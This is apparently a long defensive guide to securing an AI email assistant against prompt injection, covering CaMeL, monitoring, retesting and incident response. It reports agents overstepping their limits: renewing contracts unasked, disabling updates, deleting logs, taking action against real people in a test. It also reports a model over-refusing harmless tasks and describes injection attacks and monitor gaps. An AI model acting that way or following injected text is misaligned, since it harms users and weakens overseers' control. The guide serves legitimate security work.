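Much of this work needs only a diagram and a list of permissions. One person can play a hijacked model and ask for whatever would do the most harm, while another checks the permissions and says what the software would allow. Because the exercise assumes that the model has failed, the group can concentrate on what would stop the damage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends a similar exercise, in which the team traces the path from untrusted text to a harmful action and identifies an independent limit on that action. If the group can't find such a limit, it has identified a problem before anyone has written code. A diagram can't show how often an attack would succeed or whether busy employees would read an approval request.

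The argument for starting early is based more on experience than on measurement. Majumdar and colleagues report no experiments or costs, and they concede that some lessons from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI. Microsoft says that checks on third-party components and on the identity of agents are hard to add later and cost substantially less at the start, but it gives no figures. The claim is still plausible. Blocking outside mail changes one setting on a server, but giving the assistant its own identity affects every system that now accepts the employee's login, and separating the model that reads from the model that acts means rewriting the harness.

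### Whether to use an agent

Organisations can avoid the work of securing an agent by not building one. ASD's ACSC advises them to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks of little value.

OpenAI's guide compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent process an invoice. The employee notices anything odd and asks a manager. The program applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice doesn't fit them. The agent can handle missing information and unusual wording, but it may also do something nobody asked for. In the guide's example, the agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The supplier is approved and the amount is within the payment limit, so the renewal passes every fixed check, even though it is a new contract and nobody gave the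 agent the job of signing contracts.

For the new email assistant, the designers can sort the old assistant's jobs by how much judgement they need. An ordinary mail rule can send out-of-office replies and file newsletters. A single call to a model without tools can summarize the morning's mail, and a hostile email could distort that summary but not send anything. An agent may be worth its risks for the remaining jobs, which are answering questions that require searching mail and calendars, and writing replies that depend on what the search finds.

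Fixed rules can't handle exceptions. A rule that files messages with "invoice" in the subject will miss a bill headed "June work". An employee can correct that in seconds, so the loss is small. An agent is much easier to justify when exceptions are common and each one takes real effort to correct.

### Which kinds of access to combine

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a quick way to judge an agent's access. It names three properties:

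- the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these within one session until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check.

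An attacker can steal data through an agent only if hostile text can reach the agent, the agent has access to data worth stealing, and there is a way to get that data out. The old office assistant met all three conditions. Meta uses a hypothetical email agent to show how a designer might remove each one.

| Property removed | Meta's example | What the employee loses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
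| Untrustworthy inputs | The agent reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from new customers | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| Private data | The agent has no sensitive data, as in a test environment | Nearly everything that makes it useful | The agent sends junk or misleading mail |
| Outside action | The agent writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Some speed | The person approves a bad draft, or a trusted recipient believes a false message |

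The last of these risks is easy to overlook. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) points out that letting an assistant email only colleagues prevents leaks but not deception. A hijacked assistant could still ask a colleague to approve a dangerous action or ignore a security alert, in a message from someone the colleague knows.

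The rule also allows some plainly dangerous agents. The agent that disabled security updates to keep a system running had received no hostile text, so it had only two of the three properties. Meta accepts that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers, and says the rule supplements least privilege. The rule is also weak because it applies only within one session, while notes saved from a hostile email count as untrustworthy input in any later session that reads them.

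An agent can change configuration partway through a task. In Meta's example, an agent starts on the open web with no private data, then permanently turns off outside communication before opening internal systems. An email assistant could research a new client this way, but would need a separate, supervised session to write to the client.

For ordinary mail, the sensible choice is the last row of the table, where the new assistant can read everything the employee receives but a person checks its messages before they are sent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think checking is a fairly light burden on a desktop computer, where the employee is expecting the message anyway, and a much heavier one through a voice interface. A design that tracks where data comes from can lighten the burden further by letting the assistant ask for approval only when a message contains text or addresses from outside.

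### Six ways to keep outside text from steering actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They ask instead which useful agents a developer can secure today. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that apply this principle.

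The strictest design is the action selector. The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A customer service agent, for example, might only be able to send a customer a link to their last order or to the password page. Hostile text in the order data never reaches the model. However, the developers have to think of every action in advance, which removes much of the reason for using a model.

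In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it sees any results. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another call, but it can still change what the email says.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate, isolated model and restricts what that model can return. Suppose an agent has to collect the month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can be wrongly included, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

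The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, extends this idea to longer answers. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can direct a message to "the address found in this email" without seeing the address. Ordinary software fills in the address when it runs the mail tool.

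In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program for the task before any outside text arrives. The program can include loops, conditions and calls to quarantined models, so it can handle more varied work than a plain list of steps.

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's request. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote while trying to talk it into a huge discount. The software lets the model turn the request into a database search, then deletes the request so that the customer's persuasion is no longer in the model's context when it writes its answer.

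For an email assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect fixed plans and the dual LLM pattern to reduce usefulness only slightly, because the choice and order of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. That seems right for a request such as "tell my regular collaborators that I'm away next week". It seems less convincing for another of their examples, in which the assistant replies to an email with the information the sender asks for, because the sender, who may be an attacker, decides what the assistant looks up. The assistant could follow its plan exactly (search recent mail, write a reply, send it) and still give away a confidential document. The paper acknowledges that hidden text could make the assistant add sensitive information to such a reply, so an assistant built this way also needs controls on which data goes to whom.

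### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, adds that control. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it combines separate models with older techniques for tracking data. When the employee asks for something, CaMeL works as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a program in a restricted form of the language Python.
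2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an email, a quarantined model extracts it and returns it as a value.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it, and passes the labels on to anything the program makes from that value.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

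When a sender emails to ask for information, the draft reply carries the labels of the documents it draws on. If the sender isn't a permitted reader, the policy blocks the reply, however reasonable the email sounded.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the guarantee from the first three steps as control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Hostile text may influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds even for new attacks, provided the interpreter works correctly.

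Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark. When they applied CaMeL to each agent with CaMeL's policies turned off, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average fall was 13.4 points.

Most failures happened because the model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds a folder empty can look somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for an empty folder. Sometimes an agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued normally. That may be worse than an outright failure, since an employee who gets no answer knows to do the work by hand.

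Turning on CaMeL's policies further reduces the number of tasks it completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that the number halves in AgentDojo's banking setting. An email assistant would need policies to protect confidential documents, so a buyer should ask for results with the policies on.

CaMeL also leaves some things unprotected. A hostile email can still distort a summary or the wording of a draft that the policy allows. If the employee pastes hostile text into a request, the privileged model will treat it as trusted. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking. A program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, and CaMeL doesn't label values for skipped steps. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that the tracking doesn't cover, and an attacker might learn a little from each refusal. These gaps are probably hard to exploit because the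 attacker doesn't write the program, but they make CaMeL's data protection less certain than its control over actions.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, in one of several 2026 projects that build on CaMeL. They used a proof checker to prove that the language tracks data correctly. Their banking agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Those two could succeed despite the proof because a proof covers only the property it states.

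CaMeLoT, built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the privileged model's program before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as "no message leaves before the employee approves it". If it finds one, it describes the path to the model, which tries to write a better program. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a particular recipient's address, can only be checked when the program runs. CaMeLoT also treats loops cautiously, so it will reject some safe programs. For the email assistant, it would catch a missing approval step before the agent opened any messages, which saves time and means no actions have to be undone.

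### Identity and delegation

An agent that uses an employee's login looks like the employee to every other system. Nobody can tell from the logs which of them sent a message, and an administrator can't block the agent without also blocking the employee. ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a registry so that other systems can reject unknown agents. It also lists an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive access.

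A system that receives a request also needs a way to verify whom the agent is acting for and why. OpenAI's guide suggests creating a digital token for each task that ties the agent to the requester and a permitted purpose. The agent exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one action. The credential stays out of the text that the model reads, so a hostile email can't cause the model to reveal it. When asked to answer one client, the new assistant might get a few minutes' permission to search one mailbox and save one draft. Short-lived credentials complicate long jobs, because an overnight search will fail unless someone has arranged for its credential to renew.

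In a scenario from ASD's ACSC, a customer support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up instead of having them checked for each action. An attacker compromises its scheduling component and uses the old permissions to reach sensitive account functions. The agencies also say that agents should never change their own privileges, and that any authority one agent passes to another should expire and be recorded.

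When several agents work together, Microsoft wants each to prove its identity cryptographically rather than be trusted because of its place in the workflow. That would expose an impostor, but a genuine agent can still pass on hostile text. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator assigned work to both. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A planted instruction in the database did not change the plans of the database agent or the orchestrator. But the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

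Untrusted text can become trusted when it passes from one agent to another, a failure Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. Under fairly mild assumptions, they prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents can fail this way if one of its tools returns untrusted data, even when each agent is secure on its own. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output.

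Multi-CaMeL was tested with 949 attacks per model in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks came from a fixed set, so the proof is better evidence of security than the zero success rate. In the maintenance tasks, the separate channels reduced the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

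A small email assistant can avoid the problem by staying a single agent. The company then can't plug in a ready-made calendar or travel agent, but it has one fewer boundary to defend for each agent it leaves out.

### Control of third-party tools

CaMeL trusts the descriptions of its tools, because the privileged model needs them to write a program. Anyone who can change a description can therefore give instructions to the one model that CaMeL otherwise shields from outside text. An agent without CaMeL has the same weakness, since tool descriptions are part of every model's input.

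Microsoft reports that OpenClaw's plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. ASD's ACSC warns that attackers publish tools under names that resemble legitimate ones. It also notes that models select tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommends a standard description format without persuasive language.

Microsoft advises starting with an inventory of everything the agent uses, including code, plugins, tool servers, prompt templates and tool descriptions. Before installing a component, staff should check its digital signature and origin, and scan its description for hidden instructions. They should then pin the version, so that the agent keeps using it until someone approves another. Microsoft also says to treat descriptions as code, so a supplier's change to one sentence should get the same review as a change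 to the program.

A signature shows who released a component, but a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful one. Pinning prevents silent changes but also delays security fixes. If a tool runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change what it does without changing the description the customer pinned. The agent's permissions therefore have to limit the damage a tool can do, even when it has passed every check.

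OpenAI's guide recommends treating each connection as granting specific abilities. An update may let a read-only connector write as well, and the new action should stay off until the connector's owner has reviewed it. Reviewers should also consider tools in combination. A tool that reads contracts and a tool that posts to a public website may each be acceptable alone, but together they make it possible for contracts to leak.

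Mail, calendar and document search tools would probably be enough for the new email assistant at first. Employees who want it to take meeting notes or book trains will have to wait for a review.

### Choosing the model

Choosing the model after settling the structure makes sense because the structure affects how much the choice of model matters. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent tests, every model had the same tools and faced the same attacks.

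| Model | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

CaMeL shrank the gap between the most and least vulnerable models from 36 percentage points to half a point. A company that can use a strict design like CaMeL may therefore choose a model mainly on usefulness and price. Otherwise, it should give robustness a great deal of weight.

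The low attack rates can be misleading. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but it did poorly against adapted attacks on web tasks, so it doesn't resist hijacking in general. Flash Lite completed only about a quarter of the harmless tasks, so its fairly low rate may only mean that it couldn't carry out the attacks. Fable 5 lost ground by often refusing harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

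For the email assistant, the designers could use published comparisons to rule out models that do badly across several tests, then try two or three of the rest with the assistant's own tools. They should measure completed tasks with the protections on, since CaMeL reduced task completion much less for the strongest models. A cheap model may end up expensive if it can't write a working program for a third of the requests. The designers should also keep the model replaceable and save the test tasks, because the best choice may well change within months.

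### What the employee gives up

The effect of these decisions varies greatly between requests. The first three requests in the table resemble examples from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and the last is the kind of request many people would like to make.

| Request | What the new assistant does | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the status of Project A?" | Searches recent mail and summarizes it in a quarantined model | Very little, although a hostile email could still distort the answer |
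| "Tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week" | Finds frequent contacts and shows the list once before sending the employee's own wording | A few seconds |
| "Send this person the information they want" | Drafts a reply and withholds documents that the person may not read | Some time, and a few legitimate replies that the policy blocks |
| "Go through my inbox and deal with everything" | Sorts the mail and proposes actions, which the employee then requests separately | Most of the benefit |

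The last row is the best argument against strict designs. Companies buy agents to handle work that nobody has planned in detail, and an agent that must plan everything before reading anything is poorly suited to such work. The measured losses of 13 to 22 percentage points, and more when policies are enabled, are too large to dismiss as early problems. OpenAI's guide adds that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools.

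Defenders of strict designs can reply that flexible designs have a drawback too, which appears only when someone attacks them. Nobody yet knows how to let an agent take instructions from an inbox and reliably ignore the hostile ones. The loss of completed tasks was also smaller for the strongest models in the maintenance tests, so it may shrink as models improve, although the trend was less regular in the other benchmark. And a company doesn't have to be equally strict everywhere. Under the Rule of Two, an agent that researches public websites and has no access to private data can replan freely. When a stricter agent reaches the limit of its task, it can pause and ask for more authority, as OpenAI recommends, so the employee loses some time but can still get the task done.

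This reply is weakest for work that combines private data, outside text and unpredictable steps, such as tracing a customer's complaint through years of correspondence. That work may realistically need a closely supervised flexible agent, or a person. For an assistant that any stranger can email, giving up about one task in eight seems acceptable in exchange for a guarantee that an email can't add actions. If the loss were closer to half, many employees would stop using the assistant, and the company might be better off with a few mail rules and a summarizer that can't send anything.

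## Monitoring, retesting and responding to incidents

Soon after the new email assistant launches, its supplier will update the model, employees will ask for more tools, and attackers will try things that the testers didn't. The company can prepare by turning every serious finding into a log requirement, an alert and a regression test that repeats the original test after every change to the assistant to check that the fix still works.

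### Three products from one finding

The old assistant read a hostile email, sent three files to a stranger and set off no alert. That one finding could lead to the following products.

| Product | Purpose | What the company must record |
|---|---|---|
| Log requirement | Staff can work out why any message went out | The employee's request, everything the assistant had read and its source, each tool call with its recipient and attachments, and who approved it |
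| Alert | Someone hears when the assistant tries to send company files to a new address after reading outside mail | The same tool calls within seconds, plus whether the employee has written to the address before |
| Regression test | Testers repeat the attack after each change and count the successes | The versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions, the starting contents of the mailbox and memory, and the mail server's record of each attempt |

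Investigators may need an incident's log months later, but they can wait an hour to get it. An alert needs only a few fields, but it can prevent a loss only if it goes off before the agent sends the message that causes it. A regression test needs to recreate the attack's starting conditions, because an attack rerun with an empty memory or a less cluttered mailbox may fail for reasons unrelated to the fix.

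The agent must not be able to alter its own log. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to the company's files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. If the agent's account could only add entries to the logs, the deletion would fail. The failed attempt would also be a good alert, since a patching agent has almost no legitimate reason to delete logs.

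Keeping a copy of everything the assistant reads creates a second store of confidential mail, which thieves may target. The company can reduce this risk by storing a reference to each email and a digital fingerprint of its text instead of the full text. That works only if the original still exists when someone investigates, so the mail server has to keep deleted messages for a while.

False alarms are the main difficulty with alerts, because real attacks are rare. Suppose employees start 5,000 sessions a day with the assistant and attackers hijack one session a month. An alert that catches 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would produce about 50 false alarms a day, or roughly 1,500 for every real attack, and most reviewers would soon stop reading them carefully.

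The details of the finding can help narrow the alert. New addresses and attachments are common, but a message that sends company files to an address found only in an outside email is much rarer. If the narrower alert wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, staff would see a false alarm every two days and could investigate each one properly. The narrower alert may be worth using even if it misses some attacks that the broader one would have caught.

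### Failures that develop over a session

Some failures, such as session context contamination, have no single step that an alert could reasonably flag. For example, the assistant might read an email in the morning that gives a false address for a client, and in the afternoon the employee might ask it to send that client a contract. Reading the email, looking up the address and sending the contract are all routine. Staff can detect the problem only by connecting the contract's recipient with the morning's email. The log therefore needs a session identifier and a source for each address, file and figure the assistant uses.

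In an example from ASD's ACSC, several agents share the work of planning, finding information and acting. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan repeatedly and pass vague subtasks to one another, until the extra tool calls and messages strain the system. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. One agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which inserts hostile instructions, compromises another agent and exposes sensitive data. Staff who look at individual calls might notice nothing until this last stage, but the number of calls per session would have risen much earlier.

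Running totals help with simpler cases too. A rule that flags any step opening more than 20 files will miss an agent that opens five files in each of 30 steps, or 150 in all. A useful session record would also track the number of different recipients, repeated attempts at a refused action, and how far the agent has moved from the original request, although the last is hard to measure.

In *AAGATE*, Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025) propose a monitoring platform that sends every external action through one gateway, which makes this kind of counting much easier. The platform also looks for loops, memory shortages and too much text in the model's input as early signs that an agent is becoming unstable. It then chooses a proportionate response, such as tracking the problem, alerting someone or isolating the agent. They call their combination of frameworks a "defensible hypothesis", which is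 fair because other organisations would still need to try the design.

Notes in an agent's memory can carry a problem from one session into another, so the log should record which session wrote each note. Agents that share a job need a common task identifier. Profiles of normal behaviour could easily miss an attack like the one on the purchasing agent, so fixed rules about recipients, amounts and data are still necessary.

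### When to test again

Any change to the parts of the agent that testers recorded should trigger a retest. An incident should also trigger one, because it shows that someone was wrong about a control.

| Event | What may have changed | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How the model treats hostile text, and how well it does ordinary work | All regression tests and a sample of new attacks |
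| New or altered tool | The actions available and the routes by which data can leave | Attacks that use the tool, alone and together with the others |
| Wider permission | The damage a successful attack could do | Old low-ranked findings that may now be serious |
| New data source | Where an attacker can place instructions | Indirect prompt injection through that source |
| Incident or near-miss | Confidence in the control that failed or nearly failed | That control, and similar controls on other agents |

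Changes to the standing instructions or the rest of the harness should also trigger retesting, since they can undo a lot of protection even if the model stays the same.

Many organisations test on a fixed schedule, which is easy to budget for and to show an auditor. But if a company tests every 90 days and changes arrive at random times, a change will be in use for an average of 45 days before anyone tests it. Event-driven testing can reduce that delay to zero, because the company can hold back a change until the tests pass. It also saves the cost of repeating a full test on an agent that nobody has altered.

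Event-driven testing misses changes that nobody notices. A supplier can alter a hosted model or remote tool without telling its customers. Attackers also improve while the agent stays the same, and small permissions accumulate without any one seeming to need a test. A sensible compromise is to run tests after every known change, a small automated check each day to catch unannounced changes, and a longer exercise with new attacks once or twice a year. Software should compare the agent's configuration with the last tested version and start the tests automatically, because a team under deadline pressure can usually convince itself that a change is minor.

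Huang and colleagues want to replace periodic manual red teaming with a second agent that checks the first agent's plans before it acts. This could catch a bad action as it arises. However, the checking agent also depends on a language model, so an attacker may be able to mislead both. It seems better to treat the checking agent as one more control that human testers should attack.

### Regression tests with uncertain results

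An agent can respond differently to the same attack, so testers have to run each regression test many times and fail the new version if the number of successful attacks reaches a threshold.

To set that threshold, the team needs two attack success rates, the one it has accepted and a higher one it would not want to miss. Suppose a planted email still gets the repaired assistant to draft a harmful message in 1% of attempts. The company has accepted this because an employee checks each message, but it wants to know if an update raises the rate to 10%. A false alarm is then a failed test when the rate is still 1%, and a missed failure is a passed test when the rate has risen to 10%.

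If the runs are independent and each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes in *n* runs is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Adding up these chances on each side of the threshold gives the two error rates.

| Runs | Successes needed to fail the version | False alarms, if the rate is 1% | Missed failures, if the rate is 10% |
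|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | 39% |
| 50 | 1 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 2 | 9% | 3% |
| 50 | 3 | 1.4% | 11% |
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 0.8% |

For a given number of runs, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. Only more runs can reduce both. With 20 runs, one of the two rates will be high, while 100 runs and a threshold of four bring both below 2%. Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If the update raised the success rate to only 5%, the same 100-run test would pass about 26% of the time.

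How many false alarms the team should accept depends on how much harm a missed failure could do. The team might prefer fewer false alarms if the failure is a harmless email to a stranger, but it should accept some wasted engineering time to avoid missing the theft of contracts. This tradeoff doesn't apply to fixed access limits. If the mail server is supposed to reject every outside address, even one delivered message is a failure.

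False alarms also build up across tests. A company with 40 independent regression tests, each with a 1.8% false alarm rate, has about a 52% chance of at least one false alarm every time it updates the agent. Engineers may then start to ignore failures. One solution is to run any failed test another 100 times and block the update only if it fails again. That lowers the chance of wrongly blocking an update to about 1.3%, but raises the chance of a single test missing a real failure from 0.8% to 1.6%. The team has to adopt this rule beforehand and allow only one repeat, because a team that keeps rerunning a failed test will eventually get a pass.

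Passing a retest shows only that the old attack still fails. Google's retrained Gemini model, for example, remained vulnerable to some new attacks. Testers should therefore vary the attack's wording, replace some variants regularly and record the results for new attacks separately. They should also run a set of legitimate tasks in each retest.

### Widening and narrowing access

Test results can determine how much an agent may do without approval. Under graduated autonomy, the organisation gives the agent narrow access at first, widens it when the agent meets stated criteria and narrows it when the evidence gets worse. In the illustrative criteria below, the first actions the agent may take without approval are ones that staff can easily undo.

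| Level | What the email assistant may do alone | Criteria for reaching the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarize mail and save drafts | The launch tests pass |
| 2 | Accept or decline meetings with colleagues | Employees correct fewer than 2% of 500 proposed answers, and all regression tests pass |
| 3 | Send text-only replies to colleagues | Employees correct fewer than 2% of 500 drafts, all regression tests pass, and 300 new attacks fail |

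Messages that have attachments or go to outside addresses need human approval at every level. The advice from ASD's ACSC to keep agents to low-risk tasks is a good reason for this limit, since good results at one level don't make the next one harmless.

The attack tests are essential because a good record in daily use shows little about resistance to attackers. An assistant with the old 15% weakness that received two hostile emails in six months would still have about a 72% chance of avoiding a successful attack in that time. A manager who relied on that record would be rewarding the assistant for having received few attacks. A trial period is even weaker evidence if the agent can recognise it as a test.

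Narrowing the assistant's access should be quick and largely automatic. A new model version could return it to level 1 until the tests pass, and a control incident or an alert that fails to go off could return it there until someone has investigated. A false alarm would inconvenience employees for a few days, whereas wrongly widening access could lose the company its contracts, so it makes sense to narrow access even on thin evidence but require strong evidence to widen it. Wider access should also expire after, say, six months unless a named person renews it. Otherwise, managers will grant new permissions when employees ask and rarely remove old ones.

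### Ten practices for control incidents

Even a well-tested agent may eventually break its limits. The most detailed US guidance for that situation is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). Its ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Practices | What red teaming can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Scenarios for drills and examples for severity levels |
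| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Known failures that should set off an alert |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | Attempts to keep an agent running after a stop order |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before a restart | Regression tests and new attempts to get past the limits |
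| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Practice in tracing an action to the people it affected |

The practices are meant first for developers and second for deployers. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) focuses mainly on long tasks with little human supervision, especially when the model is unreleased or has reduced safeguards. The NSA nevertheless strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices, in its press release about the guidance (NSA, 2026). A company that rents a model can ignore some details, such as watching for channels through which an agent could copy the model itself, but most of the practices suit an office assistant fairly well.

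#### Prepare

The agencies want each organisation to have a policy that sets out how it will respond to defined scenarios, and software that enforces the policy automatically. Past findings are a good source of scenarios because staff already know they can happen. The agencies also ask organisations to map and restrict the places where an agent could persist or communicate unseen. Johnson explains that agents could use these places to leave notes and work together in secret. For the email assistant, they would include its memory, the drafts folder, shared documents and calendar entries.

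Organisations also need severity scores for incidents and near-misses, and can start from the ranking they use for test findings. They might give a blocked attempt the lowest score, a reversible internal change a middle score, and a disclosure to outsiders the highest. They could raise the score by one level if the agent hid its actions or interfered with a control.

The scale should also cover hijackings. The formal definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, but staff may not know in the first hour whether there was an attacker. The NSA's press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent, which could easily include a hijacking. A company that waits to classify the incident before responding will lose time it needs to stop the agent.

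Drills show whether people can follow the policy. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, writes that many organisations have rehearsed their response to ransomware and stolen passwords, but few have updated their plans for AI incidents. The claim is plausible, but the article is a lawyer's opinion piece and gives no figures. It recommends starting with a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

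The stolen-files finding would make a good first drill. Testers repeat the attack on a copy of the assistant without telling the analysts on duty when it will happen. They measure how long the analysts take to notice the attack, stop the assistant and list the stolen files. A drill might show that the system sent an alert within seconds, but to an employee who was on holiday.

The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use more established cybersecurity or incident response firms. Both kinds of expertise seem useful, since conventional firms may know more about tracing an intrusion but less than AI evaluation specialists about why an agent attempted it.

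#### Detect

A monitor needs testing as much as the agent it watches. The team can plant known failures among ordinary sessions and count how many the monitor reports. If the team plants 60 failures and the monitor catches them all, its true miss rate could still be about 5%. A small daily test event also helps. If the usual alert doesn't arrive, the monitor has stopped working. Without this test, the problem might go unnoticed for weeks, because a working monitor may also send no alerts on a quiet day.

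A person who spent three minutes on each of the assistant's 5,000 daily sessions would need 250 hours to read one day's records. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that leading AI companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in test environments because of the volume of data. The agencies caution against relying solely on such systems. One practical compromise is for software to enforce the fixed rules, a model to screen every session, and a person to read the alerts and a random sample of 50 other sessions. Reading the sample would take about two and a half hours a day.

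METR's outside review of October 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Wider coverage is an improvement, but a deployer should also ask any supplier how often its monitors miss planted failures.

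*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that AI's capabilities have grown faster than the ability to detect a loss of control. If that is right, a lack of alerts will become weaker evidence of safety as agents improve, and organisations will have to depend more on limits that work even when a loss of control goes undetected.

#### Respond

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence, because its current input and unfinished plan may exist only while it runs. The harness should save these continuously so that staff can stop the harm without losing evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* lists investigations of misalignment incidents among the things a company should document before it continues training.

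The stop has to be fast, because an agent that makes a tool call every two seconds will make 150 calls in the five minutes a person might take to read an alert and find the right button. For the worst cases, the policy should let software suspend the agent before a person reviews the alert.

A shutdown also has to be complete. Closing the assistant's window may leave a scheduled email in the queue, a second agent working on a subtask or a login active. Testers should start several actions, order a stop and then check the mail server and other systems for later activity. A good shutdown cancels queued actions, stops every agent on the task and revokes their credentials, but keeps the log.

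#### Recover

The seventh practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its response after agents in a cybersecurity test went beyond the limits of their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the evaluations and their environments.

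By 1 October the institute had made those changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It described the work as a first phase. Publishing the conditions for a restart makes it harder to resume just because a pause has become inconvenient, and lets outsiders ask whether the institute met them.

The company could set similar conditions for its email assistant. Before a restart, testers would rerun the attack or task that caused the incident, try other routes to the same harm and confirm that the alert now works. Engineers would clear any notes left in the assistant's memory and issue new credentials. The assistant would then return at level 1. Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, after staff have told them the relevant risks. These test results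 are a large part of what executives need to know.

#### Report

The last three practices concern the people affected, the government and the public. The first is usually the most urgent, because if the assistant sent out a client's contract, the client may need to warn others or change its plans that day. A log that links each message to its attachments lets the company tell the affected clients what the assistant sent and when, instead of sending a vague notice to every client.

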